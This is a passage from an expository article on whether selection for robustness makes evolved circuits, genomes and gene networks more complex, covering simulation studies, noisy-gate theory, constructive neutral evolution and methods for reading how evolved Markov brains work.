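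Liard and colleagues explain this with a ratchet, in which each added gene makes a simple solution harder to reach. For example, a lineage's first gene might encode a triangle of the right height and width but place it at 0.48 instead of 0.50. Their target is 0.5 high and 0.2 wide at its base, so the mismatch is 38 per cent of the target's area. A second gene can fill part of the gap on the right, and a third, encoding an inhibiting protein, can trim the excess on the left. If both corrections are triangles 0.1 high and 0.11 wide at the base, the mismatch falls to 27 per cent and then to 16.

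A mutation that moved the first gene to exactly the right place would now raise the mismatch to 22 per cent, because both corrections would have become errors. Before the third gene appeared, the same mutation would have lowered the mismatch from 27 per cent to 11. Deleting either correction now also does harm, while a fourth gene could still bring a small gain. Selection keeps picking the best available next step, and those steps lead further from the simple solution. (Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the genome.)

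The lineages behaved as this explanation predicts. The complex ones gained 0.16 in fitness on average between generations 10,000 and 250,000, and only 8 of the 236 that were complex at the start of that period were simple at the end. Most lineages took one path or the other very early, often before generation 1,000.

Duplication was crucial to the complexity that Liard and colleagues observed. When they switched off all large rearrangements, including duplications, and raised the rate of small mutations to compensate, 98 of 100 populations ended up simple, compared with 25 of 100 in the matching original runs. Duplications were frequent in the motion-detector experiment too, but its populations began with a perfect score, so a ratchet driven by small gains in fitness could not have started.

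The researchers then raised the mutation rate of the final populations by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, up to a ceiling of one mutation of each type per thousand base pairs, and let them evolve for another 100,000 generations. Of the 463 runs that began with complex organisms, 156 became simple. These were 144 of the 219 runs at the ceiling rate and 12 of the 244 at lower rates. Organisms that remained complex also lost genetic information. Liard and colleagues conclude that strong enough selection for robustness can overcome the ratchet, because a genome that mutates very often cannot maintain many genes.

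Higher mutation rates also give a lineage more chances to become simple again, which could produce some of the switches without any selection for robustness. But the extra mutations probably don't explain all of the switches. Populations that moved from the highest original rate to the ceiling underwent about four times as many mutations as they had between generations 10,000 and 250,000, yet the share that became simple was eight times as large (46 per cent compared with 5.6 per cent).

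### Robust to a mutation, fragile when copied

Liard and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that a single mutation was about twice as likely to leave fitness unchanged in a complex organism as in a simple one, except at the highest mutation rate, where the difference was not significant. Complex organisms were therefore more robust to individual mutations, but they had lower replication robustness, which counts every offspring, because their longer genomes acquired more mutations each time they replicated.

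Suppose that a simple genome has 500 base pairs and 20 per cent of its mutations are neutral, while a complex genome has 2,000 base pairs and 40 per cent are neutral. At one mutation per 10,000 base pairs, the simple genome receives an average of 0.05 mutations per replication and the complex one 0.2. By the growth formula, 96 per cent of the simple genome's offspring have no harmful mutations, compared with 89 per cent of the complex one's. Doubling the neutral fraction from 20 to 40 per cent cuts the share of harmful mutations only from 80 to 60 per cent, so it increases the proportion of unharmed offspring only if the genome grows by less than a third.

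Leclerc made a similar argument about models of gene networks in *Survival of the sparsest* (2008). Sparse networks were more robust once Leclerc accounted for the disadvantages of complexity, and selection favoured them when the number of connections could evolve. Earlier models had suggested that densely connected networks were more robust, but researchers had measured robustness in a way that left out these disadvantages.

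Tsuda and Kawata (2010), in *Evolution of Gene Regulatory Networks by Fluctuating Selection and Intrinsic Constraints*, found both kinds of robustness in one model. They simulated populations of 100,000 organisms, each with a network of genes that switch one another on and off. The first organisms had ten regulatory genes and two genes that determined their traits. Fitness depended on how close the traits were to an optimum, which could move, and each unit of gene activity slightly reduced fitness.

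After 50,000 generations, Tsuda and Kawata introduced single mutations into the genes that affected the traits. In large networks these mutations seldom abolished a trait and usually changed it only slightly, which the researchers attribute to duplicate genes that shared functions. Small networks were fragile when mutated, but they had fewer genes in which mutations could occur, so Tsuda and Kawata describe them as fragile to laboratory knockouts but robust to the mutations that arise naturally.

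The large networks evolved when the optimum moved unpredictably and at a moderate pace, because duplicating a gene then often brought the traits closer to their new optimum. Selection for robustness did not produce them. When the optimum barely moved, networks stayed small even if duplications were ten times as common as deletions.

That result is compatible with the idea that an excess of duplications enlarged the motion detectors, because surplus duplications could add gates to the detectors without adding genes to these networks. In Tsuda and Kawata's model, an extra copy of a gene increases the amount of its product, which does harm if the traits are already close to their optimum, whereas an exact copy of a gate in a motion detector changes nothing. Selection was also much more effective in populations of 100,000 than in populations of 100.

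Evidence from living things gives some support to the small-target view. *On the contributions of topological features to transcriptional regulatory network robustness* (2012) attributes most of the robustness of the regulatory networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* to their sparseness. In both organisms, a few regulators with little cross-talk between them control a much larger set of genes.

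However, the sparsest network is not always the most robust. *Estimating optimal sparseness of developmental gene networks using a semi-quantitative model* (2017) tested how well model networks withstood the removal of connections and the activation of genes at the wrong time or place. Networks with an intermediate density of connections were best at withstanding both.

### Robustness without a change in size

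A network with a fixed number of parts can become more robust only if those parts are rearranged. Kikuchi (2024), in *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, evolved gene networks with exactly 40 genes and 120 links to produce a high output when given an input signal and a low output otherwise. Each new copy received exactly one mutation, which cut one link and added another, so large networks could not receive more mutations than small ones.

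Kikuchi compared evolved networks with randomly sampled networks of equal fitness, to separate the effects of evolution from the properties that any network good at the task would tend to have. The evolved networks had far fewer essential links, defined as links whose removal reduced fitness to below 0.5. The difference was greatest among one-way switches, whose output stays high after the signal has gone. Some one-way switches in the random sample had more than 90 essential links, and one had 109. In the fitness range that Kikuchi examined, evolution produced few one-way switches, and all of them had few essential links.

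Kikuchi examined 42 evolved one-way switches with no essential links. In 39 of them, the input and output genes activated both themselves and each other. The remaining links strengthened this four-link core and often provided detours around it. (The absence of essential links partly reflects a lenient threshold, since cutting the link from input to output reduced fitness to about 0.5 in most of these networks.) The random network with 109 essential links spread its function over nearly all its links, and Kikuchi could find no such core or other simple motif in it. In this comparison, the networks with more redundancy were easier to describe because most of them shared a simple core.

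"Simpler" can also describe what a network does. In *Robustness as an Evolutionary Principle*, Bornholdt and Sneppen randomly added or removed links in networks of on-off units. Their only selection rule was to keep a change if the old and new networks behaved identically from a randomly chosen starting state. The resulting networks settled into much shorter repeating cycles than random networks with the same number of links, and about half of their units stopped switching altogether. Their behaviour became simpler, but they didn't necessarily have fewer links.

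*Evolving Complexity is Hard* (2022) also concerns the complexity of the functions that logic circuits compute, rather than how many gates they contain. Relatively few circuits compute any given complex function, and mutations easily stop those circuits from computing it. Selection for robustness can therefore favour simple functions as well as small circuits. The parity and motion-detection experiments largely avoid this effect, because their tasks specify the function in advance.

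### Why the motion detectors grew

The choice of measure cannot fully explain why the motion detectors and the parity circuits gave different results. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues used a summed loss, which already accounts for the larger target that a bigger circuit presents, and it still fell in most of their evolved detectors.

A more likely reason is that the circuits started with different amounts of surplus. An extra part can itself break, so it increases replication robustness only if it prevents more harm than it adds. The hand-written motion detector was close to the smallest possible, so removing gates could hardly make it more robust. The parity circuits first solved their task with about five times as many gates as necessary, so removing some of the surplus was an easy way to reduce harm.

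The experiments also allowed different mutations. A single duplication could give a motion detector a working backup. Milano and Nolfi's parity circuits changed one number at a time, so a backup required several suitable changes in a row. They left duplication and deletion to future work. The available mutations can matter a lot, as they did in Aevol, although selection for robustness did not cause the growth there. One could test their effect here by giving the parity circuits a duplication mutation and starting some of them from a 12-gate design. If selection for robustness still made them smaller than lineages without competition, the motion detectors' growth would look much more like a product of surplus duplications.

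The table compares the experiments. In it, "larger target" means that extra parts carried no direct penalty but gave mutations more places to do harm.

| Study | Perturbation | Measure of robustness | Price of extra parts | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues | Mutations, including gene duplication and deletion | Summed loss from removing each gate | Larger target | More essential gates |
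| Milano and colleagues | Mutations to gates and wiring | Share of offspring at least as fit as their parent | Larger target | Fewer working gates, with or without competition |
| Milano and Nolfi, no faults | Mutations to gates and wiring | Share of single mutations that are neutral | Larger target | Fewer working gates with competition, more without |
| Milano and Nolfi, with faults | Gates failing in operation, plus mutations | Score on the worst faulty trials; share of neutral mutations | Larger target for faults and mutations | More working gates |
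| Liard and colleagues, original rates | Small mutations and large rearrangements | Share of offspring that keep their parent's fitness | Larger target | Usually more complex, despite lower robustness |
| Liard and colleagues, raised rates | The same, up to 1,000 times as often | The same | Larger target, hit more often | Simpler, mainly at the highest rate |
| Tsuda and Kawata | Mutations, with a moving optimum | Effect of one mutation on the traits | Cost of gene activity, plus larger target | More genes if the optimum moves moderately, few if it barely moves |
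| Kikuchi | One rewired link per copy | Number of essential links | None, as size is fixed | Fewer essential links |

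## When does surviving damage require more parts?

Extra parts can add almost as many failures as they prevent, or slightly more, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a circuit needs all five of its gates, and mutation destroys each gate with probability 0.01. An offspring then inherits a working circuit with probability 0.99⁵, or 0.951. If three gates can do the same job, shrinking the circuit raises this to 0.99³, or 0.970. The alternative is to keep two copies of the five-gate circuit and add a combiner, a few gates that merge the copies' outputs into one.

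### The price of a backup

If a broken copy sends no signal, the combiner can pass on whatever signal arrives. Each copy fails with probability 0.049, so both fail with probability only 0.0024. But the combiner has no backup. With a two-gate combiner, the whole circuit works with probability 0.9976 × 0.99², or 0.978, which makes it more reliable than the three-gate design. With a three-gate combiner, that probability drops to 0.968, and the circuit is less reliable than the three-gate design.

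More generally, let n be the number of gates in the original circuit, m the number in the smallest circuit that does the same job, c the number in the combiner, and p the chance of losing any one gate. When failures are rare, the original fails with probability about np and the smallest circuit with probability about mp. The duplicated circuit fails if the combiner breaks or both copies do, with probability about cp + (np)². It is therefore more reliable than the original when c + n²p is less than n, and more reliable than the smallest circuit when c + n²p is less than m. In the example n²p is 0.25, so duplication improves on the original if the combiner has at most four gates, but improves on the three-gate design only if the combiner has one or two.

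The error rate also matters, because two copies are little help if damage often hits both. The table gives the probability that each design survives.

| Design | Gates | 1% loss per gate | 5% loss per gate | 10% loss per gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 5 | 0.951 | 0.774 | 0.590 |
| Smaller circuit | 3 | 0.970 | 0.857 | 0.729 |
| Two copies, two-gate combiner | 12 | 0.978 | 0.856 | 0.674 |
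| Two copies, three-gate combiner | 13 | 0.968 | 0.813 | 0.607 |

The smaller circuit overtakes the two copies with the simpler combiner at a loss rate just below 5 per cent. At very low rates the copies do better again, but there is hardly anything to gain. If each gate has a one in 10,000 chance of loss, two copies and a two-gate combiner improve on the original by only 0.0003, an advantage so small that chance would outweigh it in a population of 100. Selection is therefore most likely to favour backups at intermediate error rates.

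A direct fitness penalty for each part can also outweigh the benefit of extra parts. The 12-gate circuit has seven more gates than the original and gains 0.027 in fitness at the 1 per cent rate. A penalty of about 0.4 per cent per gate would cancel that gain.

Backups require many more gates if a broken copy can send false signals instead of falling silent. The circuit then needs at least three copies and a majority vote, which takes four ordinary two-input gates. The resulting 19-gate circuit works with a probability of 0.954, barely better than the original five gates.

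These conditions fit the contrast between the motion detectors and the parity circuits. Gates in a motion detector can share an answer neuron, so combining two copies requires no extra parts, and a deleted gate stops sending a signal. In the parity circuits of Milano and colleagues, a single gate produced the output, so a second copy of the circuit would have needed a combiner. For these reasons, and because only the parity circuits had much room to shrink, backups should protect the motion detectors better, while smaller circuits should work better in the parity experiment. Selection for robustness is therefore a credible cause of surplus gates in the motion detectors, but it doesn't explain why the number of essential gates rose.

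### Gates that fail while they work

For a different kind of damage, random errors during operation, mathematicians have proved that some tasks require extra parts. The theory goes back to John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He assumed that every gate gives the wrong output with a small probability ε each time it operates, independently of everything else in the circuit. No circuit can then be more reliable than the gate that delivers its answer. Von Neumann asked whether errors must accumulate as a computation gets longer, or whether a good design can keep the error rate low.

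The basic tool is a gate that outputs whatever the majority of its three inputs say. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1 per cent, inputs that are wrong 5 per cent of the time give an output that is wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. Repeating the vote at each stage lowers the error rate to about 1.03 per cent and keeps it there. If ε is one in six or more, voting doesn't help, and repeated votes move the error rate towards 50 per cent.

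Von Neumann used this to show that any circuit has a reliable version if ε is below 0.73 per cent, but his construction roughly triples the number of gates for each step in the circuit's longest chain. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which von Neumann compared with the number of electrons in the universe.

A second construction, multiplexing, needs far fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and each gate with N gates that work in parallel. Two more layers of N gates then push a mostly active bundle closer to fully active and a mostly inactive one closer to fully inactive. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active and as 0 if at most 7 per cent are. With gates that err 0.5 per cent of the time, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction in about 3 per cent of operations, and bundles of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion.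 Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors. Engineers of the time could not build that, though he thought such numbers were not unreasonable for a nervous system.

Later work found how much of this redundancy is unavoidable. Dobrushin and Ortyukov showed in the 1970s that any function computable with L perfect gates can be computed reliably with on the order of L log L noisy gates. They also argued that parity requires that many. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found two questionable steps in that argument and gave a new proof. Any reliable circuit for the parity of n inputs needs on the order of n log n noisy gates, whereas about n perfect gates are enough.

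The proof treats part of each gate's noise as noise on its incoming wires. Parity changes whenever a single input changes, so the circuit has to read nearly every input correctly, which requires reading each one several times. Suppose each wire is wrong 1 per cent of the time and everything after the wires is perfect. With 100 inputs and a majority vote over three wires for each, the circuit gets parity wrong about 3 per cent of the time. With 10,000 inputs, a vote over three wires is barely better than guessing, and it takes seven wires per input to bring the error below 1 per cent. The number of wires per input has to grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the total number of wires for n inputs grows as n log n.

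*Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (Gács and Gál, 1994) extended the result beyond parity. A function has sensitivity s if, for some setting of the inputs, flipping any one of s inputs alone would change the answer. Computing such a function takes on the order of s log s noisy gates. The function that checks whether all n inputs are 1 has sensitivity n, because flipping any one input when they are all 1 changes the answer.

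But this logarithmic overhead is a worst case. Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* recounts Pippenger's proof that almost all functions need only a constant factor more gates under noise. Almost all functions of n inputs already need close to 2ⁿ/n gates without noise, far more than n log n, so the lower bound implies no overhead for them. It implies overhead for functions that are highly sensitive but need few gates without noise.

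Parity is such a function, and Milano and Nolfi used it as the task in their experiment with gates that failed during operation. Their circuits grew under those faults, as the theory would suggest. But the theorem describes how size must grow as inputs are added, so it gives no useful prediction for a circuit with only four inputs.

### Why the theorems don't cover mutation

All these bounds depend on independent failures, which von Neumann called "an unrealistic assumption". Real components may fail together, or fail more often under some inputs than others. Gál considers the opposite extreme, in which an adversary chooses which gates to break. No circuit survives if the adversary can break the output gate, so Gál lets it break only a small constant fraction of the gates at each level, and also relaxes the task. The circuit must always be right when the correct answer is one of the two values,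 but when it is the other value, the circuit must be right only if all sufficiently similar inputs have that answer too. Under these rules, circuits with a number of gates proportional to n can handle every function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. Parity is one of these functions, but the relaxed task makes it trivial, because changing any one input flips the answer.

An inherited mutation differs from both kinds of fault. A noisy gate makes fresh errors throughout its life, while a mutated gate has the same defect every time its owner uses it. Von Neumann's example of a memory loop, which stores one bit by passing it round repeatedly, makes the difference clear. If the loop errs with probability ε on each pass, the stored bit is still right after s passes with a probability of

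½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

If each pass around the loop has a 1 per cent chance of error, the probability that the memory is correct falls to 0.57 after a hundred passes, which makes it almost useless. If instead mutation has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the loop when an organism is born, 99 per cent of organisms have a loop that works for life.

Noisy gates therefore require constant correction inside the circuit, but mutation doesn't. A lineage can also survive mutation by producing enough offspring, because selection removes the damaged ones. No circuit has to withstand every mutation, so there is no equivalent theorem that it must carry backups. For inherited damage, the comparison between backups and smaller circuits still decides. (The results on how large a neural network must be to resist altered inputs are different again, because there the parts work and the input is what has changed.)

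### The paradox of robustness

A backup that starts as a plain copy may not remain one. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that protecting a system from component failure weakens selection on the components, which then decay until the system depends on the protection. Frank calls this the paradox of robustness.

Suppose that building the five-gate circuit from a more fragile kind of gate raises fitness by 2 per cent, but mutation destroys each fragile gate with a probability of 0.02, twice the usual rate. In the unprotected circuit, the switch lowers the chance of survival from 0.951 to 0.904, which outweighs the gain. In the circuit with two copies and a two-gate combiner, using fragile gates in the copies lowers it only from 0.978 to 0.971, so selection favours the switch. Losing the backup (one copy and the combiner) would then lower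 the chance of survival by 0.067, to 0.904, compared with a drop of 0.027 before the switch. Selection therefore acts much more strongly against losing the backup, even though the circuit is slightly less reliable than it was with the original gates.

*Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) models a receptor that must respond to the right molecule and ignore wrong ones. Wrong molecules fall off the receptor faster, by a factor of 1 + δ, and the receptor waits for a time τ before it signals. A correct molecule is still attached after the wait with probability e^(−τ), and a wrong one with probability e^(−(1 + δ)τ). Either a larger δ or a longer wait makes the signals more accurate, but a larger δ carries a fitness penalty and a longer wait also loses correct signals. When Frank made wrong signals more harmful, the best waiting time rose. Because the longer wait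 filtered out more wrong molecules, δ evolved to a lower value than it reached with the waiting time held fixed.

Components can decay because selection favours ones that need fewer resources or because harmful mutations accumulate. Frank expects the first cause to matter more, since mutation is a weak force. *Evolutionary design of regulatory control. II* (Frank, 2019) reached a similar result for systems that correct their own errors through feedback. The better the feedback, the more genetic variation and random fluctuation the components accumulate.

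These models show decay but not growth in complexity, since the receptor has two traits at both the start and the end. Frank argues that complexity grows because new layers of protection keep arising and the system can't shed the old ones. This is plausible, but it is a verbal argument about what happens over many rounds.

Frank (2023) concedes in *Robustness and complexity* that "it is challenging to find compelling examples in biology", because researchers would have to trace both the origin of a protective mechanism and the later decline of what it protects. The best example Frank found is from computer storage. Manufacturers once made hard drives very reliable, at great expense. Engineers then began to spread data across arrays of cheap disks, with a controller that stores partly redundant pieces and rebuilds the contents of any disk that fails. A single failure no longer mattered much,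 so designers chose cheaper disks that failed more often. The storage system became reliable and more elaborate, even though its disks were less reliable than before.

The disk example supports the economic logic, but people chose those disks and can redesign the whole system. Biological evidence supports part of the process. Susan Lindquist's work showed that Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, can mask the effects of genetic variants that would otherwise cause misfolding. Such variants can accumulate while Hsp90 is present and do harm if it is lost. This shows that protection can hide defects, as the paradox requires, but not that layers of protection build up repeatedly. In 2007 Frank proposed testing the idea by evolving microbes in the laboratory, or by tracing how older protective mechanisms changed after new ones appeared.

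Frank also uses the paradox in *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?* to explain why so many factors influence each gene's activity, far more than an engineer would include. He compares two ways in which n factors could combine, when each contributes a variance of σ². If they add up, the trait's variance grows to nσ². If they average out, it shrinks to σ²/n, so extra factors make the trait more stable. Selection for robustness can then favour more factors, each of which may decay once the others dilute its errors. The result depends heavily on averaging, which in effect combines the factors without needing an extra part to do so.

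Frank then compares densely wired genomes to artificial neural networks, which also have dense connections arranged in many layers. Dense wiring lets many small adjustments change the output gradually, so learning can proceed in small steps without getting stuck. Frank suggests that densely wired genomes may adapt quickly for the same reason. This comparison concerns the effects of dense wiring once it exists. Engineers deliberately gave neural networks that wiring, so the comparison is not evidence that training a network to be robust would make it more complex. Frank did not measure how such training affects a network's complexity or how hard the network is to understand.

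### More parts without selection for robustness

Systems can also accumulate parts simply because adding one does less harm than removing one. Soyer and Bonhoeffer used simulations in *Evolution of complexity in signaling pathways* (2006; abstract quoted on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, 2006) to study why the protein pathways that carry signals in cells are more complex than their jobs require. They started with pathways of three proteins and let mutations duplicate or delete proteins and change the interactions between them. The pathways grew because duplications tended to be less harmful than deletions and so survived selection more often.

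This asymmetry is strongest in a circuit that needs every gate. Deleting any gate from the four-gate motion detector lowers its score by at least a third, while adding an exact copy of a gate has no effect. Even if duplications and deletions were equally common, selection for detecting motion would remove nearly all the early deletions but not the duplications. Repeating the motion-detector experiment with equal rates could therefore still produce growth without any selection for robustness. The comparison with a lineage that has no competitors is a better test, because that lineage would also lose harmful deletions and keep harmless duplications.

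Once spare parts exist, a process called constructive neutral evolution can make them indispensable. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a group at Dalhousie University in the 1990s and the name to a 1999 paper by Arlin Stoltzfus. The process begins with excess capacity, such as a spare copy of a gene. The spare makes some previously harmful mutations harmless, so they can spread through the population by chance. Mutations that damage a part are more common than mutations that restore it, so dependence on the spare tends to increase. Selection acts only at the end, by removing individuals that lose a part the system has come to depend on. Unlike the Aevol ratchet, where each added gene raised fitness, this process involves no improvement at any step.

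In Frank's account, selection favours a protective mechanism because it protects, and decay follows, whereas in constructive neutral evolution the protection is there by accident or for some other reason. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, argue that the same could happen to animal behaviour, although most proposed cases involve molecules.

Some of those cases seem hard to explain as adaptations. Certain single-celled organisms called ciliates keep one copy of their genome with many genes cut up and out of order. They have to reassemble these genes to make working proteins. Once the machinery for reassembly exists, mutations that scramble genes further do little harm, and few mutations would put the pieces back in exactly the right place. Kinetoplastids, another group of single-celled organisms, extensively edit the RNA copies of some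 mitochondrial genes before making proteins from them. These proteins do the same jobs as those of related organisms that don't need such repairs.

These cases show that elaborate machinery can exist without a visible benefit, but not how it arose. Experiments on a proton pump in fungi give better evidence of that. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* credits Finnigan and colleagues with showing experimentally how a ring of identical proteins can come to need different ones. After a gene for such a protein duplicates, the proteins made from the two copies can each lose the ability to fit in some positions of the ring, until the ring needs both.

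More recent evidence is still indirect. *Recurrent evolution of selfishness from an essential tRNA synthetase in Caenorhabditis tropicalis* describes toxic genes that may have survived in a nematode worm because the worm already had proteins that happened to destroy the genes' products. The researchers favour constructive neutral evolution as the explanation but can't rule out that the genes were useful at first. The original interaction between the proteins and the gene products may also no longer exist in living worms.

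The same process could have added essential gates to the motion detectors. Suppose that a mutation duplicates the four-gate detector's NAND gate, which outputs 1 for three of its four input combinations. Either copy can stop outputting 1 for one of those three combinations without harm, as long as the other copy still outputs 1 for it. If each copy loses a different combination, the detector needs both copies, so it has five essential gates instead of four.

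This can even make the detector look as if it had evolved for robustness. Duplicating the NAND gate lowers the detector's summed loss from 156 to 99. If one copy then stops responding when only its first input is on, and the other when only its second is on, they become the pair of NOT gates that can replace the NAND gate. Selection for robustness would have opposed both of these changes, which make the extra gate essential, because the first raises the sum to 118 and the second raises it to 137. The final detector still has more essential gates and lower sensitivity than its ancestor, the pattern that Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues found in most of their evolved brains.

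Chance could produce such pairs fairly often. Two gates can cover three combinations between them in 27 ways, and in 12 of these both gates are essential. If mutation moved a pair freely among the 27, the pair would be in one of those 12 arrangements 44 per cent of the time. Selection for robustness would favour the other 15, in which at least one gate is a spare.

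## Does a more complex circuit hide how it works?

A circuit can be complex because it has many parts, has spare copies of them, spreads one function over several parts, or uses one part for several functions. How much this complexity hides the way the circuit works depends on the investigator's method. An investigator can record a part's activity and look for something that the activity matches, or remove the part and see what goes wrong.

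### Four ways to be complex

A circuit with many parts mainly takes longer to study. A circuit could delay a signal with a chain of two memory cells or 20, and much the same description would fit both. Each cell shows the signal a few steps late, and removing any cell stops the signal. The longer chain requires ten times as many tests, but each test gives a clear result.

When a circuit has spare copies of its gates, removing a gate to find out what it does gives misleading results. If every gate in the four-gate motion detector has a twin with the same connections, none of the eight single removals has any effect. Removing two gates at once has no effect for 24 of the 28 possible pairs, because the score drops only when both twins are lost. With three copies of every gate, as in the earlier example, all 12 single removals and all 66 double removals are harmless, and only 4 of the 220 possible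 triple removals lower the score.

Duplicating the gates hardly affects reading, because twins are always active together. Removal also works if the investigator keeps each unnecessary gate out while testing the rest. The first twin tested in each pair can then be removed without harm, but the second is essential, so eight tests leave a working four-gate detector.

Spreading a function over several parts is less of a problem for removal. For example, two NOT gates can replace the detector's NAND gate, and removing either one shows that it is essential. But neither gate's activity fully matches the answer they produce together. In extreme cases, no single part's activity reveals anything about the result.

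When one part serves several functions, removing it damages several behaviours, which shows that the part matters but not what it does. Its activity is also ambiguous. If a neuron fires whenever either of two unrelated things is present, and each is present half the time, its firing raises the probability of each only from one half to two thirds. An investigator who tests a single behaviour may find a clear role for the part and miss its other functions.

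### Information that no single part carries

Clifford Bohm, Douglas Kirkpatrick, Victoria Cao and Christoph Adami introduced a way to measure how brains spread information over their parts, in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*. They start from entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The information that X carries about Y is

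I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is entropy and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both together. If X is a fair coin and Y always copies it, each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the pair, so X carries 1 bit about Y. If X and Y are separate coins, the pair has an entropy of 2 bits and X carries no information about Y.

The fragmentation of a variable is the number of nodes in the smallest set that predicts it. The investigator chooses how accurate the prediction must be, and here it has to be perfect. A fragmentation of 1 means that a single node can predict the variable, while 3 means that some set of three nodes can but no smaller set can.

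Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov brains to remember a stream of random bits. Each brain had one input, eight memory nodes and five outputs, which had to repeat the bits that had arrived 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Of 250 runs, 100 produced a perfect brain. The simplest solution just passed each bit from node to node, so every output had a fragmentation of 1.

In another perfect brain, the last output, o5, had a fragmentation of 2. It was the exclusive-or (XOR) of two memory nodes, m2 and m7, so it was 1 when exactly one of them was 1. All four combinations of m2 and m7 were equally common, so o5 was equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of m2. In the formula, m2 and o5 have 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits together, so m2 carries zero information about o5. The same is true of m7. Together, the two nodes determine o5 and carry the full 1 bit. The one-time pad in cryptography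 uses XOR in the same way, combining a message with a random key so that the result looks random to anyone without the key.

The brain used this encryption only to delay a bit. A third memory node, m6, held the bit first, and m2 copied it one step later. Then m7 took the XOR of m2 and m6, combining the bit with the next one. By then m2 held that next bit, so taking the XOR of m2 and m7 cancelled it and left the original bit in o5. For example, if the bit is 1 and the next one is 0, m7 holds 1 and m2 holds 0, so o5 becomes 1. If both bits are 1, m7 holds 0 and m2 holds 1, so o5 still becomes 1.

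Removing either node would show that it matters. If m2 always held 0, m7 would copy m6 and o5 would copy m7, so the output would repeat the right bits one step too early. If m7 always held 0, o5 would copy m2 and the same error would occur. Because the bits are random, the output would be right only half the time in either case. An XOR pair is thus the reverse of a spare copy, since it is easy to detect by removing a node but not by reading nodes one at a time.

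When information is fragmented across nodes, investigators can read sets of nodes together, but the number of sets grows quickly. Eight memory nodes form only 255 sets, whereas 100 nodes form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Bohm and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is currently limited to small networks. A network can also be complex inside even when fragmentation at its outputs is low. In one brain they studied, each of the five outputs could be predicted from a single node, yet four of the memory nodes took part in a cycle of encryption and decryption.

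### The hardest brains to read were fragile

Bohm and colleagues also tested whether brains with more complex information flow were less robust. They used a harder task, in which a brain moves left or right to catch or avoid falling blocks, depending on the blocks' size and direction. The brain has four sensors with a gap in the middle, so it must combine what it senses over time. The researchers drew an arrow to each node from every node whose state one step earlier helped to predict it, and measured complexity by the number of arrows.

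The researchers describe three perfect brains in detail. The simplest used two memory nodes, and one of them stored the movement and set the motors in the last quarter of each trial. The most complex used all eight memory nodes, and information took up to five steps to get from its sensors to its motors. They could not work out an algorithm from its diagram. Parts of the diagram were also ambiguous, because two different sets of nodes predicted the same node equally well and the wiring allowed either to be the cause. Redundant information can therefore make it harder to learn how a circuit works from its diagram, as well as by removing parts of it.

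To measure robustness, the researchers made 100 mutants of each perfect brain at the usual mutation rates and divided the mutants' average score by the original's. Brains with more arrows tended to lose more of their fitness. The researchers found the same pattern in recurrent neural networks they evolved for the task, in which every memory and output node receives a weighted sum of all the inputs and memory nodes.

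More complex Markov brains may simply have more gates for mutations to hit. Bohm and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result for recurrent networks, because those all have the same number of weights. But a network with few arrows may have many weights that don't affect its behaviour. Mutations to those weights would be harmless, so the network could still have fewer places where a mutation does damage.

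The result is also only a correlation among finished brains. All the populations evolved at the same mutation rates, so it doesn't show what stronger selection for robustness would have produced. The number of arrows is also only an indirect measure of how hard a brain is to understand, and the researchers did not measure that difficulty separately. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the most robust circuits are generally the hardest to understand. One reason may be that an XOR pair fails if either node fails, whereas a spare copy protects against the loss of the other. If selection for robustness acts on such circuits, it should favour copies over encryption.

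### Can an automatic method recover a known circuit?

Neuroscientists often have recordings of a brain's activity but no complete wiring diagram. To trace the flow of information, some use transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's state helps to predict another's next state. If X is the first neuron's present state, Y is the second's, and Y′ is the second's next state, then

TE = H(Y′ | Y) − H(Y′ | Y, X).

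Here H(Y′ | Y) is the uncertainty about Y′ for someone who knows Y, and H(Y′ | Y, X) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows X.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested this method on their evolved motion detectors and sound locators, whose real wiring they knew. They first worked out how it should perform on single gates with random inputs. It is exactly right for COPY and NOT. An AND gate's output has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but transfer entropy attributes only 0.31 bits to each input, so 0.19 bits are unaccounted for. For XOR, it attributes nothing to either input.

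They then recorded every neuron in each brain while it processed all possible inputs, and counted any transfer entropy above zero as a link. To find the real links, they combined the wiring with a logic table covering all 65,536 states of the brain's 16 neurons. The table below gives the results.

| Result | Motion detectors | Sound locators |
|---|---|---|
| Real links that the method found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
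| Unconnected pairs that it wrongly linked | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Correct links per brain, on average | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links per brain, on average | 15.2 | 34.4 |

The false-alarm rates look low only because most neurons do not influence one another. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's influence on itself, and on average fewer than 30 of these were real links. So more than half of the links the method found were false, about 54 per cent in motion detectors and 62 per cent in sound locators. Some ran backwards, from effect to cause, which can happen when a regularly repeating signal creates accidental correlations.

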